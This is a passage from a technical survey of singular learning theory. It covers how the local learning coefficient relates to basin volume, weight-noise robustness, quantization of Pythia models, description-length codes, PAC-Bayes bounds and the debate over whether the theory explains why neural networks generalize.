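∫ λ̂(β) d(log β)

At β = 0 only the Gaussian pull remains, and its integral has a known value. Measuring λ̂ over the whole range from β = 0 upward and taking the area under the curve would therefore give an effective log volume, whereas a single λ̂ gives only the curve's height at one point.

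### What volume measurements have found

Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, used the straight-line method with 500 random directions per network, and usually defined the basin as the region where the training loss is below 0.1. They didn't correct for the underestimate, arguing that the differences they found were larger than the errors. Basins almost always shrank as the training set grew. For one network trained on handwritten digits, the greatest distance to the edge was proportional to the number of training examples raised to the power −0.18, as that number varied over three orders of magnitude. A thousandfold increase in data would divide that distance by about 3.6, and would divide the volume by roughly 10^55,000 in a network with 100,000 parameters.

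Fan and colleagues also compared the basins of different networks on the same loss. Networks trained on all 60,000 digits had smaller basins on the loss for 60 of those digits than networks trained only on those 60, but higher test accuracy (97.7% versus 67.5%). The basins of networks learning modular arithmetic also shrank steadily over a long period in which training loss barely changed and test accuracy rose sharply. A larger basin therefore doesn't always indicate a better solution, although Fan and colleagues did find that, within a fixed dataset, optimizers that reached larger basins tended to do better.

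The size of a basin also depends on how far from the trained weights it is measured. Bae and Jeong (2026), in *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks*, studied classifiers with about 2,500 parameters. At each distance from the trained weights, they averaged exp(−100 × loss) over all directions, using a sampling method checked against a theoretical calculation for a single-layer model. The logarithm of this average fell steeply near the trained weights and then leveled off. The steep part was steeper when examples with different labels were more closely intermixed, but farther out the curves fell at nearly the same slow rate. Bae and Jeong conclude that no single local measure of flatness can summarize such a profile. This also applies to λ(w*), because it describes only the limit of small tolerances.

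Some studies measure the volume of all weight settings that fit the training data, wherever they lie. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, found that for a small network and spiral-shaped data, most of this volume had very high test accuracy. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, counted such settings in networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1. With 30 handwritten digits as training data, the most common test accuracy among perfectly fitting settings of their base network was 28.5%, while gradient descent reached 58.7%. With 600 digits, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%. Evidently, gradient descent does not find solutions in proportion to their volume, at least when data are scarce, so even knowing a basin's exact volume would not be enough to determine how likely training is to find it.

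### Perturbations that adapt to the landscape

λ̂ also measures a kind of robustness, since λ̂/(nβ) is the average rise in loss under the sampler's perturbations, which are smaller in steeper directions. Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation σ for every weight doesn't adapt in this way. It raises a loss of x² by σ² on average, and a loss of x⁴ by 3σ⁴.

The table compares the two for three losses in one dimension, with nβ = 10,000 and no pull toward w*. The step is the root-mean-square distance the sampler moves.

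| Excess loss | λ | Sampler's step | Rise under sampler | Rise at σ = 0.01 | Rise at σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 1/2 | 0.0071 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| 100x² | 1/2 | 0.00071 | 0.00005 | 0.01 | 100 |
| x⁴ | 1/4 | 0.058 | 0.000025 | 0.00000003 | 3 |

The first two losses have the same coefficient, but noise of the same size raises the second a hundred times as much. At σ = 0.01, x⁴ is over 3,000 times as robust as x², although their coefficients differ only by a factor of two. Once σ exceeds about 0.58, x⁴ is less robust than x² despite its lower coefficient.

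The loss increase from a worst-case perturbation can be even less closely related to λ. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights and its excess loss is the sum of the squares of r of them, so λ = r/2. A random perturbation of length ρ raises the loss by ρ²r/1,000 on average, which is proportional to λ. The worst perturbation of that length raises it by ρ² for any r from 1 to 1,000.

Large language models show this gap between random and worst-case perturbations. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, added random Gaussian noise to the weights of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Benchmark scores stayed nearly the same up to some noise level and then collapsed. For Qwen2.5-7B, they established with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions leave its score on a safety benchmark exactly unchanged at σ = 0.01.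 When they searched for the most harmful direction, even the smallest step they tried, scaled in the same way as the noise, destroyed every ability they tested. The flat region appears mainly in scores that mark each answer right or wrong. Measures based on the probabilities the model assigns, which are closer to the loss behind λ̂, changed smoothly.

### Does λ̂ predict the damage from noise?

Urdshals and colleagues made the direct comparison in an appendix to their work on compression. They added Gaussian noise to the weights of Pythia language models at checkpoints from training and recorded the noise scale σ at which the loss had risen by 0.5. They did this once with the same noise scale for every weight (absolute noise) and once with a scale proportional to each weight's size (relative noise).

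Checkpoints with a higher λ̂ mostly tolerated less relative noise, as expected, but the relationship was mixed for absolute noise. Urdshals and colleagues think this is probably because the weights change in size during training, so the same σ is a larger disturbance at some checkpoints than at others. Other thresholds for the rise in loss gave similar patterns.

The mixed result is odd given how they measured λ̂. They used nβ = 30, so a λ̂ of 15 means the sampler's perturbations raise the loss by 0.5 on average. The strength of the pull was 300, which by itself would give each weight a standard deviation of 1/√300, or about 0.058. In directions where the pull outweighs the loss, the sampler's target distribution is therefore absolute Gaussian noise, so λ̂ should track the damage from that noise best. One possible reason it didn't is that the chains ran for only 100 to 200 steps, with a step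 size adapted to each weight, and may never have spread out that far.

The agreement for relative noise is also weaker evidence than it looks, because λ̂ rises steadily during training for most of the models. A plot of tolerated noise against training step looks similar to the plot against λ̂, and anything else that changes steadily during training would correlate with robustness too. A stronger test would compare networks trained for the same time to the same loss but with different λ̂.

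A network's robustness also depends on the source of the noise. *TPV* (2025) treats training noise, label noise, quantization and pruning in one framework, where the variance each causes in a network's predictions depends on how much the perturbation overlaps with directions of high curvature. One can also train for robustness to a particular kind of noise. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) compares training under random weight noise with sharpness-aware minimization, which trains against worst-case perturbations. Both methods can produce networks that tolerate noisy weights, and both worked better when the perturbation strength varied during training. The intended use is analog hardware, which can't store weights exactly.

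### Weights, not inputs

The local learning coefficient and the curvature at a minimum don't measure robustness to changes in the input. Take the model y = wx with inputs of variance 1. The excess squared error is (w − 1)² if the true weight is 1 and (w − 100)² if the true weight is 100. The two minima have the same coefficient and the same curvature, so the same noise in w increases the error equally. But adding 0.01 to the input changes the output by 0.01 in the first model and by 1 in the second.

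Robustness to input perturbations must therefore be measured separately. For instance, *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026) perturbs the inputs and estimates an upper bound on the resulting error without using the weights.

Chen and colleagues point out one connection between robustness to weight changes and robustness to input changes. A language model's first layer multiplies the input by an embedding matrix. If some change to that matrix makes the model fail on an input, then some change to the input, treated as a vector of continuous numbers, produces the same embedding and the same failure. This holds when the matrix can produce every possible embedding, which they say is true of current models. However, the argument is about whether a harmful change exists, whereas λ̂ averages over random changes and can be low even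 if changes in a few directions are disastrous.

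## Compressibility and description length

Each halving of the tolerance requires λ more bits, so a network with a low coefficient should be easier to compress. Urdshals and colleagues developed this idea into a theorem about codes and a rough formula for rounding weights. The theorem, however, concerns the learning coefficient of the true distribution, not the LLC of one trained network. In language models, they found a correlation between estimated coefficients and compressibility, but it also has simpler explanations.

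### Two-part codes

Suppose a sender wants to transmit n examples to a receiver in as few bits as possible. If both assign probability p(x) to an example x, they can use a code in which x takes about −log₂ p(x) bits, so an example with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits. The message is short if p fits the data well, but the receiver has to know p first. A two-part code consists of a description of p followed by the data encoded using p.

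The minimum description length (MDL) principle favors the model with the shortest total message. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) writes the total as

L(H) − log P(x|H)

where L(H) is the length of the description of model H, and the second term is the length of the data x encoded with it. A more complicated model is worth describing only if it shortens the data by more than its description costs.

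An exact real-valued weight would take infinitely many bits, so the sender has to round. In a regular model the right precision is about 1/√n per parameter, because n examples cannot determine a parameter much more precisely than that. This takes ½ log₂ n bits per parameter, or about 10 bits for a million examples. With d parameters the total is (d/2) log n in natural logarithms, the same penalty as in BIC.

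*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) notes that choosing the precision is awkward for neural networks and describes a prequential code that avoids that choice. The sender and receiver both fit the model to the examples sent so far and use its predictions to encode the next one, so the sender never transmits any parameters. If the predictions are averages over the Bayesian posterior, the total length is exactly the free energy F_n, so the learning coefficient already governs the length of this code. Urdshals and colleagues show that a two-part code, which must specify a single distribution, can match this length up to a bounded error.

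### A code with excess length λ log n

Sending rounded weights would waste bits, because many weight settings give the same distribution. Urdshals and colleagues instead lay a finite grid over the distributions that the model can produce, dense enough that each of them has a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most ε from some grid point. Let Vol(W) be the volume of the whole parameter space and V(ε) the volume of the weight settings whose distributions are within ε of a given grid point. The codeword for that grid point has length

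log(Vol(W)/V(ε))

If one weight setting in 1,024 lies within ε of a grid point, naming that point takes 10 bits. Distributions that many weight settings produce get short codewords, so they count as simple under this code.

The volumes around neighboring grid points overlap, so the implied probabilities can add up to more than 1, which is impossible for a decodable code. Urdshals and colleagues argue that a careful choice of grid points keeps this problem small. If no weight setting lies near more than k grid points, making every codeword log k longer solves it.

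The sender picks the grid point closest to the distribution that fits the data best. The redundancy R_n is the excess of the total message over the length the data would need if both sides knew the true distribution. Naming the grid point costs about λ log(1/ε), and using a slightly wrong distribution for n examples costs about nε. A finer grid raises the first cost and lowers the second. Their sum is smallest at ε = λ/n, so the best tolerance is of order 1/n. An even finer grid would be pointless, because the best-fitting distribution is itself about 1/n away from the truth. With a tolerance of this order,

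R_n = λ log n − (m−1) log log n

up to an error that stays bounded in probability.

For Watanabe's two-neuron tanh network, when the true function is zero, the leading term is about 13 bits at a million examples. Sending all four parameters at the precision suited to a regular model would take about 40 bits.

The λ in this theorem is the learning coefficient of the true distribution, calculated over the whole parameter space. Weight settings that compute the same function get the same codeword even if their LLCs differ, as they do in Muta and Imaizumi's linear network. The theorem therefore does not bound how far one can compress a particular set of trained weights.

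### What the theorem assumes

Some weight setting must reproduce the true distribution exactly, which is unlikely for a language model trained on real text. The examples must be independent and have finitely many possible values. Every distribution in the model must give each value at least a fixed minimum probability, p_min. This lower bound makes the Kullback–Leibler divergence behave like a squared distance, so two distributions close to a third are also close to each other.

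Urdshals and colleagues call the independence assumption a severe weakness for language, since each token depends on the ones before it. They suggest treating each full context window as one example, which is reasonable for pretraining because the model trains on separate chunks of text.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and the 2,048-token windows of the Pythia models, there are about 10^9,623 possible examples, so p_min can be at most 10^−9,623. The constants used to compare divergences in the proof are of order 1/p_min, so the bounded error could be as large as λ log(1/p_min), or over 22,000λ. At a million examples, the leading term, λ log n, is 13.8λ. The actual error may be much smaller, but the theorem doesn't show that λ log n is the largest term for a language model at any realistic amount of data.

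Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, drop the requirement that the model contain the true distribution. They consider the Solomonoff distribution M, which assigns each data string the probability that a universal computer outputs it when given random bits as its program. For any model with computable probabilities, they construct one program that draws a random parameter and uses it to generate data.

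The program doesn't fix the parameter exactly at the start. By the t-th example, it has narrowed the parameter down far enough that further precision would change that example's log probability by at most 1/t². These changes add up to at most π²/6, or about 1.6, however long the data. Since this program is one of those that contribute to M, the code length −log M of the data is at most

nL_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n

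plus a bounded term that includes the length of the program. The result still requires probabilities bounded away from zero, as well as Watanabe's condition of relatively finite variance, which may fail when the model cannot represent the truth. It is also only an upper bound. The digits of π, for instance, have a very short description that a neural network trained on them would be unlikely to find.

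### From basin volume to bits per weight

In practice, people often compress a network by quantization, which rounds each weight to one of n_q evenly spaced levels and so takes log₂ n_q bits per weight. Urdshals and colleagues give a less formal argument that connects this to the LLC. If the levels are a distance h apart, n_q is proportional to 1/h, and the grid divides parameter space into cells of volume h^d. Rounding is certain to be safe if the cell containing w* lies entirely inside the basin where the loss rises by at most ε. As a surrogate for this, they require only that the cell have no more volume than the basin:

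h^d ≤ V(ε)

With V(ε) proportional to ε^λ, taking logarithms and dividing by d gives the critical number of bits per weight:

b* = (λ/d) log₂(1/ε)

Describing a regular model takes ½ log₂(1/ε) bits per parameter, or 6.6 bits at ε = 0.0001. For a network with λ = d/20, it would take 0.66 bits per parameter at the same ε.

The surrogate condition is too weak to guarantee that rounding keeps the loss within the tolerance ε. For example, the loss (w₁ − c)² in two dimensions has λ = 1/2 and d = 2, so the formula gives ¼ log₂(1/ε) bits per weight. At ε = 0.0001 that is 3.3 bits, or a spacing of 0.1 if the weights run from 0 to 1. The basin is a strip of width 0.02 and area 0.02, and a grid cell has an area of 0.01, so the surrogate condition holds. But rounding can move w₁ by up to 0.05, which raises the loss by 0.0025, or 25 times the tolerance. To stay within the tolerance, a uniform grid needs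 a spacing proportional to √ε, and therefore ½ log₂(1/ε) bits per weight. This is twice the formula's value and the same as for a regular model.

The volume condition controls the average number of grid points in the basin when the grid's position is random. In the example this average is 2, but the basin contains no grid points for 80% of positions and a whole column of ten for the other 20%.

The formula gives the correct total number of bits if the code can assign different numbers of bits to different directions. Giving w₁ all 6.6 bits and w₂ none averages 3.3 bits per weight and keeps the loss within the tolerance. In a real network, the directions that affect the loss may not align with individual weights, so an encoder would first have to find and describe them.

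For ordinary rounding on a fine grid, the trace of the Hessian matters more than λ. If the rounding errors are independent and uniform between −h/2 and h/2, each has variance h²/12, and the average rise in loss is about

(h²/24) Tr H

The number of levels needed is then proportional to √(Tr H/ε), so quadrupling the trace doubles the number of levels. As the tolerance ε approaches zero, the number of bits per weight grows as ½ log₂(1/ε) for any λ, provided the trace is not zero.

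Rescaling also affects quantization but not λ. The loss (w₁w₂ − 1)² has minima at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). At the second, a grid shared by both weights has to span ten times the range, and an error in the smaller weight changes the product ten times as much. The LLC alone therefore can't determine how many quantization levels a network needs.

### Compressing the Pythia models

Urdshals and colleagues tested the connection on Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used checkpoints from training steps 2,000 to 90,000 and left out later ones because training appeared to become unstable.

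The quantization procedure clips every weight to a range from −M to M and rounds it to one of n_q − 1 evenly spaced values, including zero, with M chosen to minimize the loss of the rounded model. The critical n_q is the smallest value at which the loss rises by no more than 0.5. This threshold was chosen because the plots of loss against n_q bend there.

Within each model, the critical n_q mostly increased with λ̂ as training went on, so later checkpoints needed finer grids. Straight-line fits of n_q against λ̂ had R² values of about 0.98 or higher, but they cover only part of each training run. Urdshals and colleagues mark the excluded checkpoints in their plots but give no rule for excluding them. For the 14- and 70-million-parameter models, the checkpoint at step 90,000 is missing because the quantization method failed there. If the researchers chose the fitted range because it looked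 straight, the high R² is weaker evidence of a linear relationship, since most smooth curves have a nearly straight stretch.

Other thresholds gave similar curves. With a cruder method that sets M to the largest weight, the critical n_q still rose with λ̂, but the straight lines fitted less well.

Tensor factorization gave weaker support. This method replaces a weight matrix with a product of smaller ones by keeping only its largest singular values. Urdshals and colleagues applied it to selected layers, avoiding the first and last, and recorded the fraction of parameters left when the loss had risen by 0.5. This fraction mostly increased with λ̂, as expected, but in the largest model it leveled off late in training. In the small models it was always close to 1, because the embedding and unembedding matrices, which contain most of the parameters, were not factorized.

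For pruning, they removed attention heads at random and retrained the rest for 1,000 steps. They did not plot the critical fraction against λ̂ because the resulting loss curves were very irregular.

### Why the fits do not test the formula

The formula in Urdshals and colleagues' paper is linear in log₂ n_q, so n_q should grow exponentially with λ. They instead describe the linear rise of n_q with λ̂ as what the formula predicts. The reported R² values can't distinguish a linear rise from an exponential one. For evenly spaced values of λ̂, a straight line fitted to an exact exponential has an R² of 0.99 if n_q doubles across the whole range, and 0.97 if it quadruples.

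The tolerance is a bigger problem, because at ε = 0.5, log₂(1/ε) is 1 and the formula gives λ/d bits per weight. Since λ is at most d/2, this is at most half a bit, or about 1.4 levels. The estimates were in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters, which would mean less than 0.0001 bits per weight, so even tripling λ̂ would have no visible effect on n_q.

The formula leaves out the constant c in the volume law, which contributes −(1/d) log₂ c bits per weight. This term becomes negligible only when ε is very small. At a tolerance of 0.5 it must account for nearly all the bits, and it can change during training even if λ does not. A rise of 0.5 in the loss is also large in practice. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) points out that it reduces the likelihood to about 60% of its original value.

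The estimates themselves reflect even larger disturbances. At nβ = 30, a λ̂ of 100 corresponds to an average rise in loss of 3.3, while a model that guesses uniformly among 50,000 tokens has a loss of only 10.8. Urdshals and colleagues list unrealistic values for large networks among the estimator's known problems. They therefore compare checkpoints of the same model measured with the same settings, assuming that any bias affects all the checkpoints similarly.

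### Training time, learning rate and curvature

Urdshals and colleagues see the correlation as an independent check that λ̂ captures something meaningful in large transformers. But the correlation has the same weakness as their result for relative noise, because plots of the critical n_q against training step look much like the plots against λ̂.

Training time and model size alone predict quantization damage quite well. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* examines more than 1,500 quantized checkpoints, including Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. It uses GPTQ, a method that chooses the rounded weights to limit the error in each layer's output. The fitted rise in loss is

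0.017 D^0.53 / (N^0.23 P^5.5)

where D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters outside the embeddings, and P the number of bits per weight. If we hold the rise in loss fixed and solve for P, the bits needed increase by about 44% between steps 2,000 and 90,000. The formula makes no use of an estimated LLC.

Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) argue in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* that the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, affects quantization error more than the number of training tokens does. They measured quantization error throughout the training of SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters. The error rose early, stayed roughly constant for about 10 trillion tokens while the learning rate was constant, and jumped when the learning rate decayed. They also trained models with 160 million parameters on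 10 to 100 billion tokens. After the learning rate had decayed, these models had similar quantization errors regardless of the amount of data.

In one of these smaller runs, the trace of the Hessian, like the error, was stable while the learning rate was constant and rose abruptly as it decayed. This is what the calculation for ordinary rounding would suggest, although GPTQ's rounding errors are not independent.

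Curvature could also explain why λ̂ and the critical n_q rise together. On a quadratic loss, if the pull toward w* outweighs the curvature in every direction, λ̂ is approximately

(nβ/2γ) Tr H

With the settings used for Pythia, nβ = 30 and γ = 300, this is 0.05 times the trace. If the range of the weights stays the same, n_q would then be proportional to the square root of λ̂, and that relationship is also close to a straight line when λ̂ only doubles. The correlation would then reflect sharpness and have little to do with degeneracy. This explanation is unproven too, because the quadratic approximation may well fail at such large rises in loss.

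Ji and colleagues note that earlier estimates for models of this size did not separate the LLC from the Fisher information, which measures curvature. They computed the Fisher spectrum for all 144 attention heads and feedforward layers of Pythia-1B at 154 checkpoints. One can use this spectrum to calculate the quadratic part of λ̂ at any temperature. They compared these measurements with the effect of removing each component, but not with compressibility.

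Other predictors of compression damage don't use the loss landscape. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) uses the model's size, the fraction of parameters kept, spectral properties of the weight matrices, and the information content of the stored weights, which is about 10 to 12 bits per parameter for weights in a 16-bit format. This information content is the number of bits needed to store the weights exactly, so it can't be compared directly with λ/d, which concerns weights that only have to keep the loss within a tolerance.

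A training run like SmolLM3's would allow a better test. If λ̂ stayed flat for trillions of tokens and then jumped together with the quantization error, training time could not explain the correlation. Ruling out curvature as the explanation would require comparing networks with similar Hessian traces but different λ̂. As of December 2026, no one seems to have published either test or repeated the compression experiments on another family of models.

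## What the coefficient implies about generalization

A Bayesian learner that predicts n examples one after another has a total loss about λ log n higher than that of the best parameter. This corresponds to an excess loss of about λ/t on the t-th example, because 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n is close to log n. This λ/n law is the main proved link between the learning coefficient and generalization. It holds for a learner that averages over its entire posterior, and the λ in it is the coefficient of the whole model, not the LLC of one trained network.

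### The λ/n law

The learner predicts each new example by averaging the predictions of all parameters, weighted by their posterior probability. Watanabe shows that its expected test loss after n examples is exactly the expected rise in free energy when one more example arrives:

E[test loss] = E[F_(n+1)] − E[F_n]

If the expected free energy is nL(w₀) + λ log n, adding one example increases it by L(w₀) + λ log((n+1)/n), or about L(w₀) + λ/n. This derivation ignores the bounded error in the free energy, which could change by more than λ/n from one example to the next. Watanabe therefore proves the λ/n law separately, with an error that shrinks faster than 1/n. The proof requires an analytic loss and relatively finite variance, the noise condition that may fail for networks trained on real data.

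A regular model with d parameters trained on n examples has an excess loss of d/(2n), which is 2/n for four parameters. Watanabe's two-neuron tanh network has four parameters, but its excess loss is 2/(3n) when the true function is zero, so it needs a third as much data as a regular model of the same size to reach the same loss.

The law describes an average over datasets. Watanabe proves in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion* (2010) that, for a single dataset, the excess test loss and the excess leave-one-out cross-validation loss add up to about 2λ/n. When a given model's cross-validation loss is unusually low, its test loss is therefore unusually high.

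The generalization gap, the difference between test and training loss, is 2ν/n to leading order. The singular fluctuation ν measures how much the log likelihood of the training examples varies across the posterior. In a regular model that contains the true distribution, ν and λ both equal d/2, but in singular models they can differ. So even in theory, λ predicts the excess test loss but not the generalization gap.

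At finite n, the complexity penalty may not yet grow at the rate λ with respect to log n. The excess test loss is then roughly the penalty's current growth rate divided by n. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Vaintrob warns that the theory's approximation error for finite data could be exponentially large in something like the number of parameters.

### One network instead of an average

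A trained network is usually a single parameter setting. If we draw that setting from the posterior, its expected excess loss is (λ + ν)/n, which is the Gibbs generalization error in Watanabe's *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* (2007).

For the parameter that fits the training data best, the excess is C/n, where C comes from the maximum of a random process. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Wei, Murfet and colleagues, 2020) points out that C is generally larger than λ in singular models and equal to it in regular ones. The paper also notes that approximate Bayesian methods may not obey the λ/n law, since their free energy and test loss can have different coefficients.

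The linear network u³x, which uses the same weight in all three layers, shows why the best fit does worse than the Bayesian average. Suppose the true function is zero and both the inputs and the noise have variance 1. The best-fitting u makes u³ equal to the ordinary least-squares slope, which has variance 1/n, so the expected excess loss is 1/(2n). The Bayesian average has an expected excess loss of 1/(6n), because λ is 1/6. The best fit depends only on which functions the model can represent, and u³x represents the same functions as wx, so the extra degeneracy doesn't reduce the best fit's loss.

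Stochastic gradient descent does not sample from the posterior or find the exact best fit. Levine calls it a central open question whether the geometry of singular learning theory also predicts which solutions gradient descent selects. Lau and colleagues expect the coefficient to be useful outside the Bayesian setting but say it is unknown whether its connection with generalization still holds there.

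*Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) provides some experimental evidence that gradient descent behaves like the posterior. Wang and Murfet trained transformers to classify strings of brackets, using data that two algorithms classify perfectly. One algorithm checks that the brackets are properly nested, and the other only checks that there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. They changed the training data to raise the estimated LLC of one solution relative to the other, and the proportion of networks that learned each algorithm shifted as predicted. They still describe the match between gradient descent and the posterior as a hypothesis.

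The bracket task also shows that the law covers only test data from the training distribution. Both algorithms make no errors on such data, but they disagree about a closing bracket followed by an opening one. The algorithm with the lower LLC is more probable under the posterior, whether or not its answer is the intended one.

### Local minima with a higher loss

The law has a local version. If we confine the posterior to a small ball around a local minimum w* and the noise condition holds there, the expected test loss is

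L(w*) + λ(w*)/n

The local coefficient determines only the excess loss over L(w*). If w* is not a global minimum, more data will not remove the difference between L(w*) and the lowest possible loss.

Watanabe notes that the region the posterior selects may not have the lowest test loss. In the earlier example of two minima, one has a loss 0.001 higher and a coefficient 10 lower than the other. The posterior favors this minimum up to about 117,000 examples, but the minimum has the lower expected test loss only up to 10,000 examples, where 10/n equals 0.001. Between those two sizes, the posterior favors the minimum that generalizes worse.

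### A PAC-Bayes bound from the volume law

PAC-Bayes bounds hold at any finite n and apply to a network whose weights we draw at random from some distribution ρ. The penalty depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(ρ‖φ) between ρ and a prior φ that is fixed before the data arrive. Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, quote an early version by McAllester for losses between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every ρ satisfies

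E_ρ[L(w)] ≤ E_ρ[L_n(w)] + √((KL(ρ‖φ) + log(1/δ) + (5/2) log n + 8)/(2n − 1))

If the variance of the excess loss is at most a constant multiple of its mean, the square root can be replaced by a term of order KL(ρ‖φ)/n, which shrinks faster.

The coefficient enters through a particular choice of ρ. Take the prior restricted to the sublevel set, where the loss is within ε of its minimum, and rescale it to have total probability 1. If V(ε) is the prior probability of that set, the density of ρ is 1/V(ε) times the prior density everywhere in the set. The logarithm of this ratio is constant, so

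KL(ρ‖φ) = −log V(ε) ≈ λ log(1/ε)

up to a constant and a log log term. Choosing ε = 1/n keeps the average excess loss below 1/n, and the complexity term becomes λ(log n)/n. This is larger than λ/n by a factor of log n. It equals the Bayesian learner's average excess over all n examples, whereas λ/n is its excess at the end.

Lau and colleagues' digit classifier has d = 1,863,690 weights, n = 60,000 training images and an estimated coefficient λ of about 1,000. This makes λ/n about 0.017 and λ(log n)/n about 0.18. In a regular model with the same number of weights, λ would be d/2, and λ/n would be about 15.5. Guessing uniformly among the ten digits gives a loss of only 2.3, so a penalty based on the parameter count would be useless here.

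The figure of 0.017 is only illustrative. It uses an estimate for one network, trained by gradient descent, in place of the exact coefficient of a Bayesian learner. The estimate also comes from chains of only 400 steps with a fairly strong pull toward w*.

### Why this is not a certificate

One can't turn λ̂ into a guaranteed test loss this way. The sublevel set depends on the population loss, which is unknown. A guarantee would also need an upper bound on the divergence at the actual n. λ̂ doesn't provide one, because its error is unknown and even the exact λ does not determine the constant in the volume law.

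The constant can be much larger than the λ log n term. The prior must be chosen before training, so it cannot be a ball around the trained weights. Suppose the prior is uniform over a wide cube, and ρ lies in a smaller cube with a tenth of the width in every direction. Restricting ρ to the smaller cube adds d log 10 to the divergence. For the digit classifier this is 4.3 million, compared with 11,000 for λ log n, and it adds about 72 per example to a bound of order KL(ρ‖φ)/n. Considering all good weights, wherever they lie, might reduce this term, but the relevant coefficient would then be that of the whole model rather than the LLC.

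The local volumes that Scherlis and Belrose estimate are better suited to a certificate. They measure a neighborhood against the initialization distribution, which doesn't depend on the data. The estimates also tend to be too low, which loosens the resulting bound but doesn't invalidate it. This approach uses the volume directly, without λ.

### A finite-sample theorem

Wang and Yang prove a bound that contains λ explicitly. They consider the Gibbs posterior, which weights each parameter by exp(−nβL_n(w)) times the prior, and assume a condition on the excess loss that limits its variance to v times its mean. With β = 1/v, their bound on the average excess loss is

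(4v/n) [λ log n − (m−1) log log n + log(2/δ) + C]

with probability at least 1 − δ, where C doesn't depend on n. Unlike Watanabe's expansion, this holds at every n, and the proof does not require controlling the worst case over all parameters. But λ is again the coefficient of the whole model, and computing the bound requires knowing the unspecified constant C.

The constants are large. For squared error with predictions between −1 and 1 and Gaussian noise of variance 1, Wang and Yang's formula gives v = 36, so the factor in front is 144/n.

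Their application to matrix completion shows how large the constant C might be. Suppose we want to recover a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 2 from noisy entries, using a product of two matrices with an inner width of 5. Their formula gives λ = 343.75, while half the parameter count is 500. At a million observations, λ log n is about 4,700. They bound C only up to an unstated factor, and if that factor is 1, the main part of the bound is about 68,000. So the theorem establishes how the bound depends on n, but at this size C may matter more than λ.

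Wang and Yang also combine their theorem with a known upper bound on λ for ReLU networks. If a smaller ReLU network computes the true function exactly, λ is at most half the number of parameters in the smaller network, however large the trained one is. For example, a smaller network with 10 inputs, 5 hidden neurons and one output has 61 parameters, so λ is at most 30.5 even if the trained network has millions. This helps explain how extra parameters can be harmless to a Bayesian learner, but only when a small network can compute the true function exactly.

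### Does a low coefficient mean a simple function?

Joar Skalse argues in *my criticism of singular learning theory* (2023) that the theory doesn't explain why neural networks generalize. In Skalse's view, the λ/n law guarantees good predictions only relative to the learner's own prior. That guarantee is of little use with limited data unless the prior suits the problems we expect. Skalse also argues that the theory doesn't require functions with a low coefficient to be simple.

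Skalse's example is a model that represents polynomials of degree 4 with 15 parameters:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

The natural guess from the single data point (1, 1) is f(x) = 1, but Skalse says f(x) = x⁴ has the lowest coefficient because small parameter changes in more directions leave the function unchanged.

The learning coefficient λ is 5/2 for both x⁴ and 1 if the loss compares f with the true function over a range of inputs. Each of the five polynomial coefficients must then take a particular value, which adds 1/2 to λ whether or not that value is zero and however many parameters are multiplied together to produce it. The multiplicity, however, is 11 for x⁴ and 7 for 1, so the volume of parameters that nearly compute x⁴ is larger by a factor that grows as (log(1/ε))⁴. Skalse is right that the model is biased toward x⁴, but the bias comes from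 this logarithmic factor.

Lau and colleagues reply with an example in which the more complicated function has the smaller λ and is therefore favored. They use the model described earlier, w⁸f₁ + (1 − w⁸)f₂, which blends the identity f₁ with a random lookup table f₂ using one weight w between 0 and 1. If f₂ is the true function, the minimum is at w = 0 and the excess loss is proportional to w¹⁶. The volume of weights with excess loss below ε is then proportional to ε^(1/16), so λ = 1/16. If f₁ is the true function, the minimum is at w = 1 and the excess loss is proportional to (1 − w⁸)². Near w = 1 this is about 64(1 − w)², so λ = 1/2.

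Suppose the two functions agree on all the training inputs. The data then leave a uniform prior unchanged. The learner gives a probability of 56% to weights for which the lookup table makes up at least 99% of the mixture, and only 0.13% to weights for which the identity does. With informative data, it would learn either function quickly, with an excess loss of 1/(2n) for the identity and 1/(16n) for the table. The λ/n law holds in both cases, but the learner does not favor the simpler function.

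Lau and colleagues distinguish the LLC from Kolmogorov complexity. The LLC measures how much information it takes to move a particular model toward a solution. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function, describes the task itself and doesn't depend on the model. They agree with Skalse that a bias toward a low LLC cannot by itself explain why networks prefer simple functions. They think it possible that the LLC is in some way independent of the model for neural networks, but leave this to future work.

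### What remains to be explained

In the comments on Skalse's post, Murfet separates two puzzles. The first is how models with more parameters than classical statistics would allow can generalize at all. Murfet thinks singular learning theory comes close to solving this, apart from open questions about finite data, gradient descent and the noise condition. The second is why neural networks in particular generalize well on natural data. Murfet says the known results are far from answering this. They reduce the puzzle to why λ and ν are low for such networks and data. Skalse agreed that this stated the criticism exactly.

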